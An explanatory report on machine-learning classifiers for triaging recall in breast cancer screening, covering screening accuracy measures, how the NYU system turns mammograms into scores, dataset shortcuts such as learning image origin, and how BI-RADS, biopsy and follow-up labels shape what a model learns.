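# Machine learning for triaging recall in population breast cancer screening: accuracy, workflow and the role of human readers

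## Breast screening, recall and the measures used to judge them

Breast screening uses X-ray images, called mammograms, to find breast cancer in women who have no symptoms, so that it can be caught early, when it is easier to treat. Most women who attend are healthy, so a screening programme must decide which few to call back for further tests, a step known as recall. Trained readers, most of them radiologists, have always made that decision by looking at the images. Machine-learning classifiers, programs that learn from past mammograms to score new ones for suspicion of cancer, can now do part of this work, and screening programmes are testing how much of it to give them.

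In 2024/25, the National Health Service (NHS) in England sent 2.75 million breast screening invitations, screened 2.15 million women and found 19,291 cancers, or 9.0 per 1,000 women screened, according to NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10 year high* (2026).

### From invitation to diagnosis

Countries differ in which women they invite for breast screening and how often. England invites women every three years from the age of 50 up to their 71st birthday. Germany invites women aged 50 to 69 every two years. In the United States, the Preventive Services Task Force recommends a mammogram every two years from 40 to 74, while the American College of Radiology recommends one every year from 40.

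At the appointment, a radiographer takes two images of each breast, one from above (craniocaudal) and one from the side at an angle (mediolateral oblique). Because a mammogram flattens a three-dimensional breast into two dimensions, normal tissue can hide a tumour or overlap so that it looks like one. *MammoClean* (Zafari, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes how radiologists address this by looking for the same finding in both views of one breast and comparing the left breast with the right.

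In most European programmes two people read the images, which is called double reading. In the United States one radiologist usually reads alone. Double reading is mandatory in the NHS under *Breast screening: guidance for image reading* (2024), and specially trained radiographers may read the images as well as doctors. The two readings are not always independent, because NHS services can choose whether to hide the first reader's verdict from the second, and even where the software hides it, paperwork may reveal it. The guidance cites evidence that blind second reading finds more cancers but also produces more false alarms. In Germany the two readers work independently.

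When readers disagree, a third reader or a small panel decides whether to recall the woman, a step called arbitration or consensus. Some English services also send cases to arbitration when both readers want to recall the woman, to lower a high recall rate. In Germany a single suspicious reading is enough to trigger a consensus conference, and *Using deep learning to assist readers during the arbitration process* (Kerschke, Weigel and colleagues, 2021) reports that up to 25% of examinations reach one. Most of those women return to routine screening. Arbitration can only dismiss suspicions that a reader has already raised, so it cannot find a cancer that both readers missed, and neither can software used only at this stage.

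A recalled woman attends an assessment clinic, in England ideally within three weeks of her mammogram. Staff examine her, take more images (further X-ray views, ultrasound and sometimes magnetic resonance imaging) and, if doubt remains, take a tissue sample with a needle. This biopsy establishes whether she has cancer. *Breast screening pathway requirements* (2025) sets out the English sequence.

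Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites, where radiologists read some of the examinations with software support and some without. Across both groups, 118 of every 1,000 examinations went to a consensus conference, 42 led to a recall, about 10 to a biopsy and 6 to a cancer diagnosis. Three in four recalled women therefore did not have a biopsy, and about six in seven did not have cancer.

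### How readers record what they see

American radiologists report their findings using the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS), a scale that the American College of Radiology maintains. The percentages below are the chances of cancer that Zafari and colleagues give.

| Category | Meaning | Usual next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Incomplete | More images, or comparison with earlier mammograms |
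| 1 | Negative | Routine screening |
| 2 | Benign finding, such as a cyst | Routine screening |
| 3 | Probably benign (under 2%) | Short-interval follow-up |
| 4 | Suspicious (2–95%) | Biopsy |
| 5 | Highly suggestive of cancer (over 95%) | Biopsy |
| 6 | Cancer already proven by biopsy | Treatment |

A screening examination normally receives only BI-RADS category 0, 1 or 2. Categories 1 and 2 return the woman to routine screening, and 0 means recall. Higher categories usually come after further imaging, but Minichetti, Cereser and colleagues (2026) write in *BI-RADS v2025*, a review of the current edition, that findings which already look suspicious on the screening images should get a 4 or 5 straight away. A radiologist may also give a 0 merely because earlier mammograms have not arrived. Since 2024, US rules have separated that case from the need for new images, as the American College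 of Radiology's *Mammography FAQ* explains. When developers use a BI-RADS category as a training label, the label records a reader's suspicion, not the presence of disease.

European programmes use other scales. English services sort results into groups such as "routine recall", "recall to assessment" and "technical recall" (the images were too poor to read). "Routine recall" is easy to misread, because it means that nothing was wrong and the woman will get her next invitation in three years. In this report, "recall" always means being called back for further tests because a mammogram looks suspicious.

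### One cohort, seven measures

Suppose 10,000 women attend screening and 80 of them have breast cancer. The programme recalls 75% of the women with cancer and clears 97% of the women without it.

Screening finds 60 of the 80 women with cancer and misses 20. It recalls 298 (3%) of the 9,920 women without cancer and does not recall the other 9,622. Of the 358 women recalled in total, 60 (about 17%) have cancer. Six of the seven usual measures can be calculated from these counts.

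| Measure | Definition | In the cohort |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of women with cancer whom the programme recalls | 60 of 80, or 75% |
| Specificity | Share of women without cancer whom it does not recall | 9,622 of 9,920, or 97% |
| Recall rate | Recalled women as a share of all screened | 358 of 10,000, or 3.6% |
| Cancer detection rate | Screen-detected cancers per 1,000 women screened | 6.0 |
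| Positive predictive value of recall | Share of recalled women who have cancer | 60 of 358, or about 17% |
| Interval cancer rate | Cancers that surface after a negative screen and before the next one is due, per 1,000 screened | 2.0, if all 20 surface in time |

The cohort is invented, but its figures are close to those of real screening programmes. Its recall and detection rates are slightly below the German figures of 42 and 6.2 per 1,000. Its sensitivity matches England's. *Breast screening: reporting, classification and monitoring of interval cancers* (2024), the NHS guidance, gives about 9 screen-detected and 3 interval cancers per 1,000 women, which is a sensitivity of 9 out of 12, or 75%.

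Even at 97%, specificity largely determines the clinic's workload, because almost everyone screened is healthy. If it falls to 96%, the programme recalls 99 more healthy women and the positive predictive value drops to 13%. Raising sensitivity by ten points, which is far harder, finds 8 more cancers.

The positive predictive value also depends on how common cancer is among the women examined:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

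Prevalence in the cohort is 0.8%. Researchers often test classifiers on enriched datasets, which contain a much higher proportion of cancers than a screening population does. In one public collection, which Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) used in *TRUST* to train a classifier, prevalence is about 4%. With the same sensitivity and specificity, raising prevalence from 0.8% to 4% increases the positive predictive value from 17% to 51%.

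Positive predictive value and recall rate also differ between a woman's first screen and her later ones, when readers have earlier images for comparison. The *NHS Breast screening programme screening standards* (2024) therefore set separate limits. At a first screen, a service should recall fewer than 9% of women, and at least 8% of those recalled should have cancer. At later screens, it should recall fewer than 4%, and at least 24% of those recalled should have cancer. A programme that screens many women for the first time will look worse on pooled figures even if its readers are just as good.

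The seventh measure, AUC, evaluates a score rather than a yes-or-no decision. A classifier gives each examination a score, and somebody must choose the threshold above which a woman is recalled. Lowering the threshold catches more cancers but also recalls more healthy women. AUC is the area under the curve of sensitivity plotted against the false-alarm rate (one minus specificity) for every possible threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen examination with cancer scores higher than a randomly chosen one without, counting a tie as half. A score no better than chance has an AUC of 0.5, and one that separates the two groups perfectly has an AUC of 1.

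AUC allows classifiers to be compared without choosing a threshold, but it averages performance over the whole ROC curve, including thresholds at which half of all healthy women would be recalled. A programme with 97% specificity operates at the far left of the curve, where false positives are rare. Two classifiers with equal AUCs can therefore differ considerably at the threshold a programme would use. Shafie and colleagues add that AUC does not show how many examinations could safely skip human reading, which depends on the cancers among the lowest-scoring examinations.

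Sensitivity is hard to measure because nobody knows on the day of the mammogram how many cancers went undetected. Researchers have to wait for those cancers to appear, and the number they count depends on how long they wait. Germany screens every two years and England every three, so the English count includes an extra year of cancers, some of which may not have existed at screening. That difference alone could give equally skilled readers a lower sensitivity in England. Any comparison needs to state its reference standard, the rule by which a study decides who had cancer, including the length of follow-up.

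### What the errors cost

For most of the 298 healthy women in the cohort, a false recall means days or weeks of worry, a clinic visit and more images. Some also have a biopsy. Patient.info's *Breast screening with mammography* cites a systematic review in which distress about breast cancer lasted up to three years after a false alarm and made women less likely to attend their next screen. A false recall may therefore delay the diagnosis of a cancer some years later.

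Recalls and biopsies add up over a lifetime of screening. Shafie and colleagues cite a Canadian analysis of 1,000 women screened every two years from age 40 to 74. The women would have about 16,100 mammograms, 1,484 recalls (about 1.5 per woman) and 191 biopsies, about 126 of which would find no cancer.

A missed cancer affects far fewer women but can do much more harm to each. A normal result may lead a woman to dismiss a lump she later feels, and the tumour has time to grow. In the Canadian analysis, treatment cost about CAD$14,500 for the earliest stage and more than CAD$500,000 for some cancers that had spread to other parts of the body.

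When NHS reviewers re-examine the earlier mammograms of women with interval cancers, about 80% show no visible cancer. Another 13% show changes so subtle that most readers would have passed them, and 7% show something that most readers would have caught. If the same shares apply to the cohort's 20 missed cancers, about 16 were not visible, two or three were very hard to see and one or two were ones that most readers would have caught. Better reading of the same images, by a person or a machine, therefore has less room to improve sensitivity than the 75% figure suggests, unless software can detect signs that reviewers cannot.

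Finding an extra cancer is not always a clear benefit. The detection rate includes ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts, which made up 19% of the cancers in the German study. Some cases of DCIS would never have caused the woman any problems, and treating them harms her without benefit. Experts disagree about how many cases this applies to, and NHS policy is to keep looking for DCIS until trials settle the question. A rise in the detection rate is better evidence of benefit when interval cancers also fall.

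Countries make different judgements about how many false recalls are acceptable to find one more cancer. Kerschke and colleagues note that the Netherlands recalls 21 women per 1,000, half the German rate, and finds a comparable number of cancers. Some of Germany's false recalls may therefore be avoidable, though differences between the two populations could account for part of the gap.

### Why programmes want help, and what a classifier could do

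Double reading takes a lot of skilled labour. The cohort needs 20,000 readings to find 60 cancers, or 333 per cancer, not counting arbitration. England's 2.15 million examinations imply about 4.3 million readings a year. An NHS reader has to report at least 4,000 screening cases annually, and at the national detection rate about 36 of those women will have a cancer that the programme detects. Eisemann and colleagues describe the job as the repetitive reading of hundreds of images a week, nearly all of them normal, when programmes are already short of radiologists. The workload is set to grow because recent guidelines also recommend screening women in their forties and early seventies.

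From the late 1990s, computer-aided detection software marked suspicious spots on mammograms so that radiologists would look at them again. US clinics adopted it widely, but it did not make screening more accurate in practice.

Current classifiers score the whole examination, so they can be used in four ways. As the sole reader, a classifier decides on recall without any human reading, so its sensitivity and specificity become those of the programme. In rule-out, it removes the lowest-scoring examinations and people read the rest. Removing half of a cohort of 10,000 examinations would reduce double reading from 20,000 readings to 10,000, but any cancer in the removed half would go undetected until symptoms or the next screen revealed it.

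Sorting uses the score to decide whether one or two people read each mammogram. With one reader for the 9,000 lowest scores and two for the other 1,000, the cohort would need 11,000 human readings. A classifier used as a second reader replaces one of the two people, leaving 10,000 human readings plus arbitration. A more limited variant, the safety net, keeps both people and flags an examination only when a reader has judged it normal but the software scores it as highly suspicious. This saves no readings but is meant to catch some of the 20 missed cancers.

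## How a classifier turns mammogram images into a score

A classifier reduces the four images of a screening examination to one number. Most systems clean up the images, score each one, combine the scores and compare the result with a threshold. In *A Multi-Modal AI System for Screening Mammography*, Park, Witowski and colleagues (2025) describe nearly every part of a system built at New York University (NYU), which makes it a good worked example. They trained a first version on 496,832 examinations and a second on 768,493, all from one hospital group.

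### From image file to image score

Much of a mammogram image is black background. The NYU software finds the largest connected bright region, which is the breast, and cuts out a window of fixed size around it (2,866 by 1,814 pixels for an ordinary digital mammogram). It then shrinks the window so that the network can process it. Zafari and colleagues warn that lowering the resolution can make suspicious calcifications disappear, because these specks of calcium in the tissue are often under half a millimetre across.

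Brightness needs adjusting too, because machines encode it differently. In *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) apply the conversion tables stored in each file and invert any image in which tissue appears dark. They rescale every image so its darkest pixel is 0 and its brightest is 1, and flip images of right breasts so all images face the same way.

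Cleaning also removes the letters beside the breast that record its side and the view, because a network can use them to predict cancer. Tsue, Mombourquette and colleagues (2023), in *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography*, erased the breast from each image and trained a network on the letters alone. The network reached an AUC of 0.691 on American examinations, because images without letters were about twice as likely to come from a woman with cancer.

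The cleaned image goes to a convolutional neural network, which passes small filters across it and combines their responses, layer by layer, into features such as edges, textures and shapes. Training adjusts the filters until the output matches the labels as closely as possible. NYU adapted YOLOX, a network designed to find objects in everyday photographs. The adapted network draws boxes around possible lesions and estimates the chance that each box contains a lesion of any kind and the chance that a lesion there would be malignant. Multiplying the two gives the box's score.

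To score the whole image, the network takes the highest-scoring boxes (between 4 and 10 in the first version) and blends their features:

z = α₁q₁ + α₂q₂ + … + α_K q_K

image score = σ(w · z)

Each q is the list of features from one box. The weights α add up to 1 and determine how much each box counts. The network learns α and w during training. The function σ maps the result to a score between 0 and 1.

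The developers trained the network on labels from pathology reports, which identified the breasts with cancer, and on boxes that 52 radiologists drew around the biopsied lesions they could see. When a breast had cancer but no box, the developers switched off the part of training that teaches the network to draw boxes, because the network would otherwise have learned to treat the tumour as background.

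NYU also uses digital breast tomosynthesis, which takes X-rays from several angles and reconstructs the breast as about 70 thin slices. The software scores every slice and keeps the highest-scoring box at each position across the slices. Separate networks handle ordinary mammograms, tomosynthesis and the flat images that the machine computes from the slices. On NYU's own test set, their AUCs were 0.910, 0.933 and 0.915, and combining all three gave 0.945.

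### From image scores to an examination score

The simplest way to combine the image scores is the maximum rule, which uses the highest one as the examination score. Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues use it for their examination-level results. It suits cancers that show in only one view, but a single false alarm in any image can raise the score of the whole examination. If each of a healthy woman's four images had a 3% chance of crossing the threshold, and the errors were independent, the rule would flag 11.5% of healthy women. Images of the same woman resemble each other, so the real figure would fall between 3% and 11.5%.

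Park et al. and Tsue et al. average the views of each breast, then take the higher of the two averages. If the left breast scores 0.70 and 0.30 in its two views and the right scores 0.10 and 0.20, this method gives 0.50, while taking the maximum of all four views gives 0.70. Averaging reduces false alarms from overlapping tissue, which seldom looks suspicious from both angles, but it lowers the score of a cancer visible from only one. NYU then averages over an ensemble of up to 12 networks and several slightly shifted crops of each image, which reduces the effect of any single network's errors.

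Both rules work on finished scores, so they cannot take into account that a patch of tissue is new since the last screen or has no counterpart in the other breast. *A deep learning algorithm for reducing false positives in screening mammography* (Pedemonte, Tsue and colleagues, 2022) replaces the fixed rule with a second model. A first set of networks analyses each image separately. The second model then combines their outputs across views and breasts with the woman's age, her earlier mammograms and the BI-RADS category from her previous examination to produce one score.

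This is closer to how radiologists work, but it makes the score depend on records that may be missing. Earlier images and results were available for 71% of examinations at one American centre, 36% in the British data and 4% at a chain of American clinics. Including the previous BI-RADS category also makes the score partly reflect an earlier reader's opinion. The NYU system uses neither age nor earlier mammograms. Park and colleagues list the lack of earlier images as a limitation, because radiologists avoid some false recalls by checking whether a finding has changed.

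### Location marks and the threshold

The boxes that help produce the NYU score can also show a radiologist where to look. Park and colleagues counted a box as correct if its centre lay within 100 pixels of the lesion's centre, or within half the diagonal of the radiologist's box. With one false box allowed for every two images, the first version marked 88.5% of breasts with cancer and the second marked 97.6%, each on its own test set.

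When NYU put the first version into use at 18 sites, it hid the boxes, partly out of concern that they would sway radiologists too strongly. The screen showed only a colour for each breast, green for a score below the threshold and grey for a score above it. The team found the lowest-scoring breast with cancer in its test set, at the 34.86th percentile, and set the threshold one percentile lower for safety.

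Pedemonte and colleagues instead set a target sensitivity and chose the threshold to meet it. A sensitivity of 99% required a threshold of 0.02094, and 97% required 0.03584. Both teams chose low thresholds because they wanted to identify examinations very unlikely to contain cancer. A programme could use the same scores to suggest recalls, but it would need a much higher threshold.

### Why the score is not a probability

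In the data used to develop NYU's first version, 8,193 of 938,289 breasts (0.9%) had cancer. A network that classified every breast as cancer-free would be right more than 99% of the time, so ordinary training does little to improve on that. Developers call this shortage of positive examples class imbalance, and they usually correct for it by training the network on positive examples far more often than they occur in the data.

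In each pass through the data, NYU used every image from a breast with a biopsied lesion and an equal number of randomly chosen images without one. Benign lesions outnumbered cancers by more than three to one, so only about a tenth of the images showed a breast with cancer. Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues put 20 positives in every batch of 80 images, where a batch is the small group that the network processes before each adjustment.

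A network trained this way behaves as if cancer were common. If its scores match the frequencies in its training batches, a simple correction converts them into real chances:

real odds = score odds × (odds of cancer in the programme ÷ odds of cancer in the batches)

If 25% of the images in the training batches are positive but 0.8% of women have cancer, as in the cohort from the previous section, a score of 0.5 means a 2.4% chance of cancer and a score of 0.9 means 18%. Correcting for this difference keeps the examinations in the same order, so it leaves the AUC unchanged. A threshold of 0.5 has no special meaning, and a threshold that suits one mix of women may not suit another.

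Test data can distort results in the same way. Pedemonte and colleagues tested on collections with extra cancers, so they reweighted the case types before calculating any figure that depends on their proportions, such as the share of examinations below the threshold.

### What different collections contain

A network can learn only from the examples it receives, and researchers have limited access to realistic ones. Kendall, Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues (2024), in *Full Field Digital Mammography Dataset from a Population Screening Program*, reviewed the main collections while preparing their own from Newfoundland and Labrador, Canada. The table draws mainly on their review.

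| Collection | Origin | Size | Contents | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBIS-DDSM | United States, scanned film | 1,644 cases | Benign and malignant lesions, no normal examinations | Public |
| CMMD | China | 1,775 patients | Benign and malignant lesions, no normal examinations | Public |
| VinDr-Mammo | Vietnam | 5,000 examinations | BI-RADS categories, no biopsy results | Public, with registration |
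| RSNA | United States and Australia | About 8,000 patients | About 2% positive | Public |
| Newfoundland | Canada | 5,997 examinations | Screening, 2.5% with cancer | Public |
| EMBED | United States | 116,000 patients | Screening and diagnostic | One fifth public, the rest on request |
| OPTIMAM | United Kingdom | 172,282 women | Screening, with many added cancers | By application |
| CSAW | Sweden | 499,807 women | Screening | On request |
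| ADMANI | Australia | 629,863 women | Screening | Mostly closed |
| NYU | United States | 319,621 patients | Screening and diagnostic | Private |

The largest mammogram collections are closed or restricted, and two of the most widely used public ones, CBIS-DDSM and CMMD, contain no normal examinations. A model trained on either one alone learns to distinguish malignant lesions from benign ones, but screening requires deciding whether an examination contains anything suspicious when almost all are normal.

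Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues cite work in which one group of models reached an AUC of 0.905 on INbreast, a Portuguese collection of 115 cases, but no more than 0.621 on the Newfoundland data.

The Newfoundland collection has a higher share of difficult cases than normal screening, though it is much closer to normal screening than CBIS-DDSM or CMMD. It contains 4,332 normal examinations, 1,516 false alarms and 149 cancers. Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues give the prevalence as 1.29%, but 149 out of 5,997 is 2.5%, about three times the rate in England. Readers had flagged 28% of the examinations as suspicious, whereas German programmes recall about 4% of women.

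### Adding cancers from other collections

Screening collections contain few cancers, so an obvious remedy is to add cases from other sources. Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues tested this in July 2026. They used Mammo-CLIP, an existing network that other researchers had trained on mammograms and their written reports. They kept the network frozen, so its filters could not change, and trained only a small final layer to turn its features into a score.

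The researchers split the Newfoundland patients into 70% for training, 10% for tuning and 20% for testing. They trained one model on the local data alone and three others on the same data plus positive cases from CMMD, CBIS-DDSM or both. All the negative cases and the whole test set came from Newfoundland, and every image went through the same cleaning steps. The researchers chose one threshold using the local-only model and applied it to all four models.

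| Training data | AUC (95% interval) | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newfoundland only | 0.737 (0.686–0.785) | 66% | 66% |
| With CMMD positives | 0.644 (0.582–0.703) | 55% | 63% |
| With CBIS-DDSM positives | 0.640 (0.576–0.695) | 55% | 66% |
| With both | 0.620 (0.550–0.684) | 53% | 66% |

Every addition made the model worse, and adding both collections made it worst. The extra positives were supposed to improve sensitivity but reduced it.

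The team then kept the same frozen network and cleaning steps but trained a new final layer to identify which collection each image came from. The new layer was almost perfect, with an average AUC of 0.9998, and correctly identified at least 98.8% of the images from each collection. Rescaling the brightness and cropping the background had not removed the differences between scanned film and digital detectors, or between manufacturers' processing methods.

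The evidence comes from one small programme. A fifth of 149 cancers is only about 30, and the analysis treated the four images of each woman as independent, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. A frozen network cannot adapt its features to new data, so training the whole network might have worked better on the mixed data. The paper describes the borrowed cases both as cancers and as "biopsy-confirmed abnormal cases". Both source collections include benign lesions, so if some of those were counted as positives, the meaning of a positive label changed along with the images.

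### Origin as a shortcut for cancer

In the mixed training data, every image from CMMD or CBIS-DDSM was positive. A network could classify all of them correctly by recognising their source, without using any sign of a tumour. This kind of shortcut lowers the training error but is useless in a clinic where all the images come from the same source.

Tsue and colleagues found this in a model trained on American examinations, where 0.9% of the screening tests showed cancer, and on British examinations from OPTIMAM, where 31.4% did. Its AUC was 0.945 on the combined test set, but only 0.838 on the American examinations alone and 0.892 on the British ones alone.

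The combined figure is higher because AUC is calculated from pairs of examinations, one with cancer and one without. In about 77% of the pairs in the combined test set, the examination with cancer was British and the one without was American. A model that gives British images higher scores will get most of those pairs right. The features this model used to detect cancer did carry information about origin, since a simple classifier could use them to tell the two countries apart with an AUC of 0.872.

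Tsue and colleagues then retrained the model, drawing cancers and non-cancers equally from both countries so that an examination's country of origin no longer predicted cancer. The model became better at finding cancer, with the AUC rising to 0.861 for the American examinations and 0.918 for the British, although the combined AUC fell to 0.920. This remedy requires images of healthy women from every source, and CMMD and CBIS-DDSM have none.

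It is less clear whether the same shortcut explains the Newfoundland results. Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues also tested their mixed models on sets that included positives from the other collections, while all the negatives came from Newfoundland. A model that relied on origin should have done extremely well on these sets, as the American and British model did on its combined set, but the AUCs were only 0.648 to 0.653, and the paper does not explain why. The experiment shows that adding outside cases hurt this model and that its features revealed which collection a case came from, but the link between the two remains a hypothesis.

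Shortcuts can also exist within a single collection. Toufah, Saad and El Hafidi (2026), in *Label leakage through file headers*, gave a simple classifier only the dimensions of each image in the Saudi collection KAU-BCMD. In one copy of the collection, the classifier separated BI-RADS categories 4 and 5 from category 1 perfectly, and in another its average AUC was 0.979. Resizing all the images to the same dimensions did not solve the problem, because four basic measures of texture and contrast still gave an AUC of 0.847.

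In the first part of CMMD, the serial number in the patient's identifier predicted malignancy with an AUC of 0.993. A network that receives only pixels cannot use that number, but the pattern suggests that benign and malignant cases were added to the collection in separate batches, which may differ in other ways. Toufah and colleagues checked only the image dimensions in INbreast and in the part of VinDr-Mammo they had, and found no such warning sign.

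### Foundation models

Mammo-CLIP is a foundation model, a network that developers first train on a large, varied dataset and then adapt to particular tasks. The initial training, called pretraining, often needs no cancer labels, so developers can use the many mammograms that have no recorded outcome. The network may learn, for instance, to fill in hidden parts of an image or to match an image with its report.

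The datasets used to train these models are growing quickly. In *A Versatile Foundation Model for AI-enabled Mammogram Interpretation*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report that Mammo-CLIP was trained on 25,355 screening mammograms, all in BI-RADS categories 0 to 2. For their own model, VersaMammo, they assembled 679,911 images from 21 datasets and used 389,100 of them for pretraining. *DBT-DINO* (2025) describes a tomosynthesis model pretrained on 487,975 image volumes from 27,990 patients.

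*Mammo-FM* (2025) argues that pretraining on varied sources helps a model perform at unfamiliar hospitals. Pretraining without cancer labels avoids directly teaching a network that an image's origin predicts cancer. But the features can still encode origin, as Mammo-CLIP's did, and a final layer trained on data in which origin and cancer are correlated could then use it to predict cancer. Scale has not removed the difficulty with new data either. VersaMammo's average AUC was 0.834 across 60 classification tests on familiar datasets and 0.759 across 20 tests on unfamiliar ones, although the two sets of tests covered different tasks, so the new data may not account for the whole drop.

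Pretraining on public collections also makes those collections less useful as independent tests. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Foundation Models for Mammography under Domain Shift* (2026), which compares 15 pretrained networks, reports that VersaMammo was pretrained on EMBED, VinDr-Mammo and RSNA. The study left out one of the two RSNA sites because its images overlap with EMBED. It kept the other site and VinDr-Mammo, and describes the possible effect of earlier exposure on its results as small but not negligible.

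## How BI-RADS grades and other labels shape what a model learns

The labels a network learns from determine what its high scores mean. Mammography researchers mostly use three kinds. A recall label records the radiologist's decision at screening, which in American data means BI-RADS 0 (recall) versus BI-RADS 1 and 2 (return to routine screening). A biopsy label records whether a tissue sample taken after recall contained cancer. A follow-up label records whether the woman was diagnosed with cancer, by any route, within a set period after her mammogram.

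### Three labels for the same 10,000 women

In the cohort from the first section, 80 of 10,000 women have cancer. The programme recalls 60 of them and misses the other 20. It also recalls 298 healthy women.

| Label | Positive | Negative | Where the label and the disease part ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 358 | 9,642 | 298 positives have no cancer, and 20 negatives do |
| Biopsy | 60 | 9,940 | 20 negatives have cancer |
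| Follow-up | 80 | 9,920 | Nowhere, if all 20 missed cancers surface in time, but about 16 positives had no visible tumour at screening |

A network that copied the recall labels perfectly would have an AUC of 1 against those labels, but it would recall the same 298 healthy women and miss the same 20 cancers as the readers did. Its AUC against actual cancer would be 0.86, because the AUC of a yes-or-no output is the average of its sensitivity (here 75%) and specificity (97%).

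In the reverse case, a network that flagged all 80 cancers and nobody else would score worse, with an AUC of 0.58 against the recall labels. It would flag 60 of the 358 positives and 20 of the 9,642 negatives.

Biopsy labels relabel the 298 false alarms as negative but leave the 20 missed cancers labelled negative too. A network that reproduced these labels perfectly would recall no healthy women but would still miss a quarter of the cancers.

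Follow-up labels count the 20 as positive, but about 16 of them have images that look normal to an expert, and the network is trained to find cancer in these too. Some of these images may contain faint signs that software could learn to use and others may contain none, but nobody can tell in advance which are which. A longer follow-up period adds more images of both kinds.

Replacing recall labels with biopsy labels changes the training data more than replacing biopsy labels with follow-up labels. The first change removes 298 false positive labels, while the second adds about four cancers that a reviewer could point to.

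### Networks trained to predict the category

In *High-Resolution Breast Cancer Screening with Multi-View Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Geras, Wolfson and colleagues (2017) trained a network to predict whether a radiologist had graded an examination BI-RADS 0, 1 or 2. They used 201,698 examinations from five NYU sites. BI-RADS 0, the grade that leads to recall, made up 13% of the training set. Fewer than 1% of screened women have cancer, so probably fewer than one in thirteen of the examinations graded 0 came from a woman with cancer. The examinations date from 2010 to 2016, when radiologists could also give a 0 because earlier mammograms had not arrived, so some of those graded 0 may have shown nothing suspicious.

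The network distinguished BI-RADS 1 from the other two categories with an AUC of 0.794, and BI-RADS 2 with an AUC of 0.787. For BI-RADS 0, the category that matters for recall, the AUC was only 0.618. Increasing the training set from 1% of the data to all of it also helped less for BI-RADS 0, raising the AUC from 0.541 to 0.618, compared with a rise from 0.534 to 0.794 for BI-RADS 1.

The team asked four experienced radiologists to assign categories to 500 of the test examinations, without earlier images or information about the patient. The reference was the category in the original report. For BI-RADS 0, the radiologists' pooled answers had an AUC of 0.650, against 0.547 for the network. For BI-RADS 2, the network did better, with 0.759 against 0.699. Averaging the network's predictions with the radiologists' gave 0.653 for BI-RADS 0, hardly more than the radiologists alone.

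A score of 0.650 from four specialists suggests that much of the difficulty lay in the labels. Geras and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Kappa was 0.24 to 0.29 between each radiologist and the recorded categories, and 0.29 to 0.50 between pairs of radiologists. If two readers used each of the three categories as often as it occurs in the training data, they would agree on about 40% of examinations by chance. A kappa of 0.25 would then mean agreement on 55% of examinations, and 0.50 agreement on 70%.

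Some of this disagreement is harmless, because confusing BI-RADS 1 with 2 does not affect recall. The original radiologists may also have seen earlier mammograms that the four study readers lacked. But the low AUC for BI-RADS 0 shows that the readers disagreed about recall as well. As a remedy, Geras and colleagues suggested using whether the woman went on to develop breast cancer as the label instead.

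Three years later, Seyyedi, Wong and colleagues (2020) reported a far higher AUC of 0.912 for BI-RADS 0 in *SCREENet*. They used flat images computed from the slices of 21,264 Stanford tomosynthesis examinations, and took the BI-RADS categories from the radiology reports. The AUC therefore measures how well the network reproduced the recall decisions of Stanford's radiologists, not how many of the women had cancer or how many cancers the radiologists missed.

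The gap between 0.618 and 0.912 on what looks like the same task is hard to interpret. The two studies used different images and different radiologists. Geras and colleagues also kept all of a patient's examinations in the same part of the data, whereas Seyyedi and colleagues describe a random split, which could have put the same woman in both the training and test sets. Their test set was small, with 100 examinations from each category, and their other results are inconsistent. A sensitivity of 96% and a positive predictive value of 95% on such a set would imply an accuracy of 97%, but the paper reports 85%.

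### From categories to biopsy results

The NYU group changed its labels in its next system, described in *Deep Neural Networks Improve Radiologists' Performance in Breast Cancer Screening* (Wu, Phang and colleagues, 2019). The group gave each breast two labels from pathology reports, one for malignant findings and one for benign. Only 5,832 of the 229,426 examinations (2.5%) had a biopsy within 120 days. The biopsies found cancer in 985 breasts and benign lesions in 5,556.

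Because there were so few biopsies, the team first trained a network on BI-RADS categories, which every examination had, and then used its filters to initialize a second network trained on the biopsy labels. They report that this improved performance significantly. The finished system had an AUC of 0.895 for malignant findings in the screening population, but only 0.756 for benign ones.

Wu and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. Benign lesions are more often invisible on the mammogram than malignant ones, and a benign label exists only if someone chose to biopsy the breast. One radiologist may dismiss a finding that another would send for biopsy. When the team used the same system to predict whether a breast would be biopsied at all, the AUC was 0.767, lower than for predicting cancer.

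*MammoSeek* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested both NYU networks on the same examinations. The first test set contained 444 examinations from the American EMBED collection, half of which had led to a biopsy. A breast counted as malignant if pathology confirmed cancer on that side within 365 days. The older network, trained on BI-RADS categories, had an AUC of 0.615, and the one trained on biopsy results had an AUC of 0.796. On 375 examinations from the Vietnamese VinDr-Mammo collection, the AUCs were 0.606 and 0.797, even though positive cases there were defined by a BI-RADS category of 4 or 5. The older network almost never chose BI-RADS 0, so it recalled practically nobody.

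The comparison favours biopsy labels but does not isolate their effect. The later network also learned from outlines that radiologists drew around the lesions, and in the original study those outlines raised its AUC from 0.840 to 0.895. It was also first trained on BI-RADS grades, so its score partly reflects both kinds of label.

### Women who never had a biopsy

Wu and colleagues counted every examination without a matching biopsy as free of both cancer and benign lesions. Most studies with biopsy labels do something similar, because programmes biopsy only women whom readers have recalled. For everyone else, the negative label depends on the reader's judgement. Epidemiologists call the resulting error verification bias. It arises when the result of the test under study influences who gets the definitive test.

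The 20 missed cancers make up only 0.2% of the cohort's 9,940 negatives, so they have little effect on training. The bigger problem is that the network gets no positive examples of the kind of cancer that readers overlook. The mislabelling also affects testing, where correctly flagging one of the 20 counts as a false alarm.

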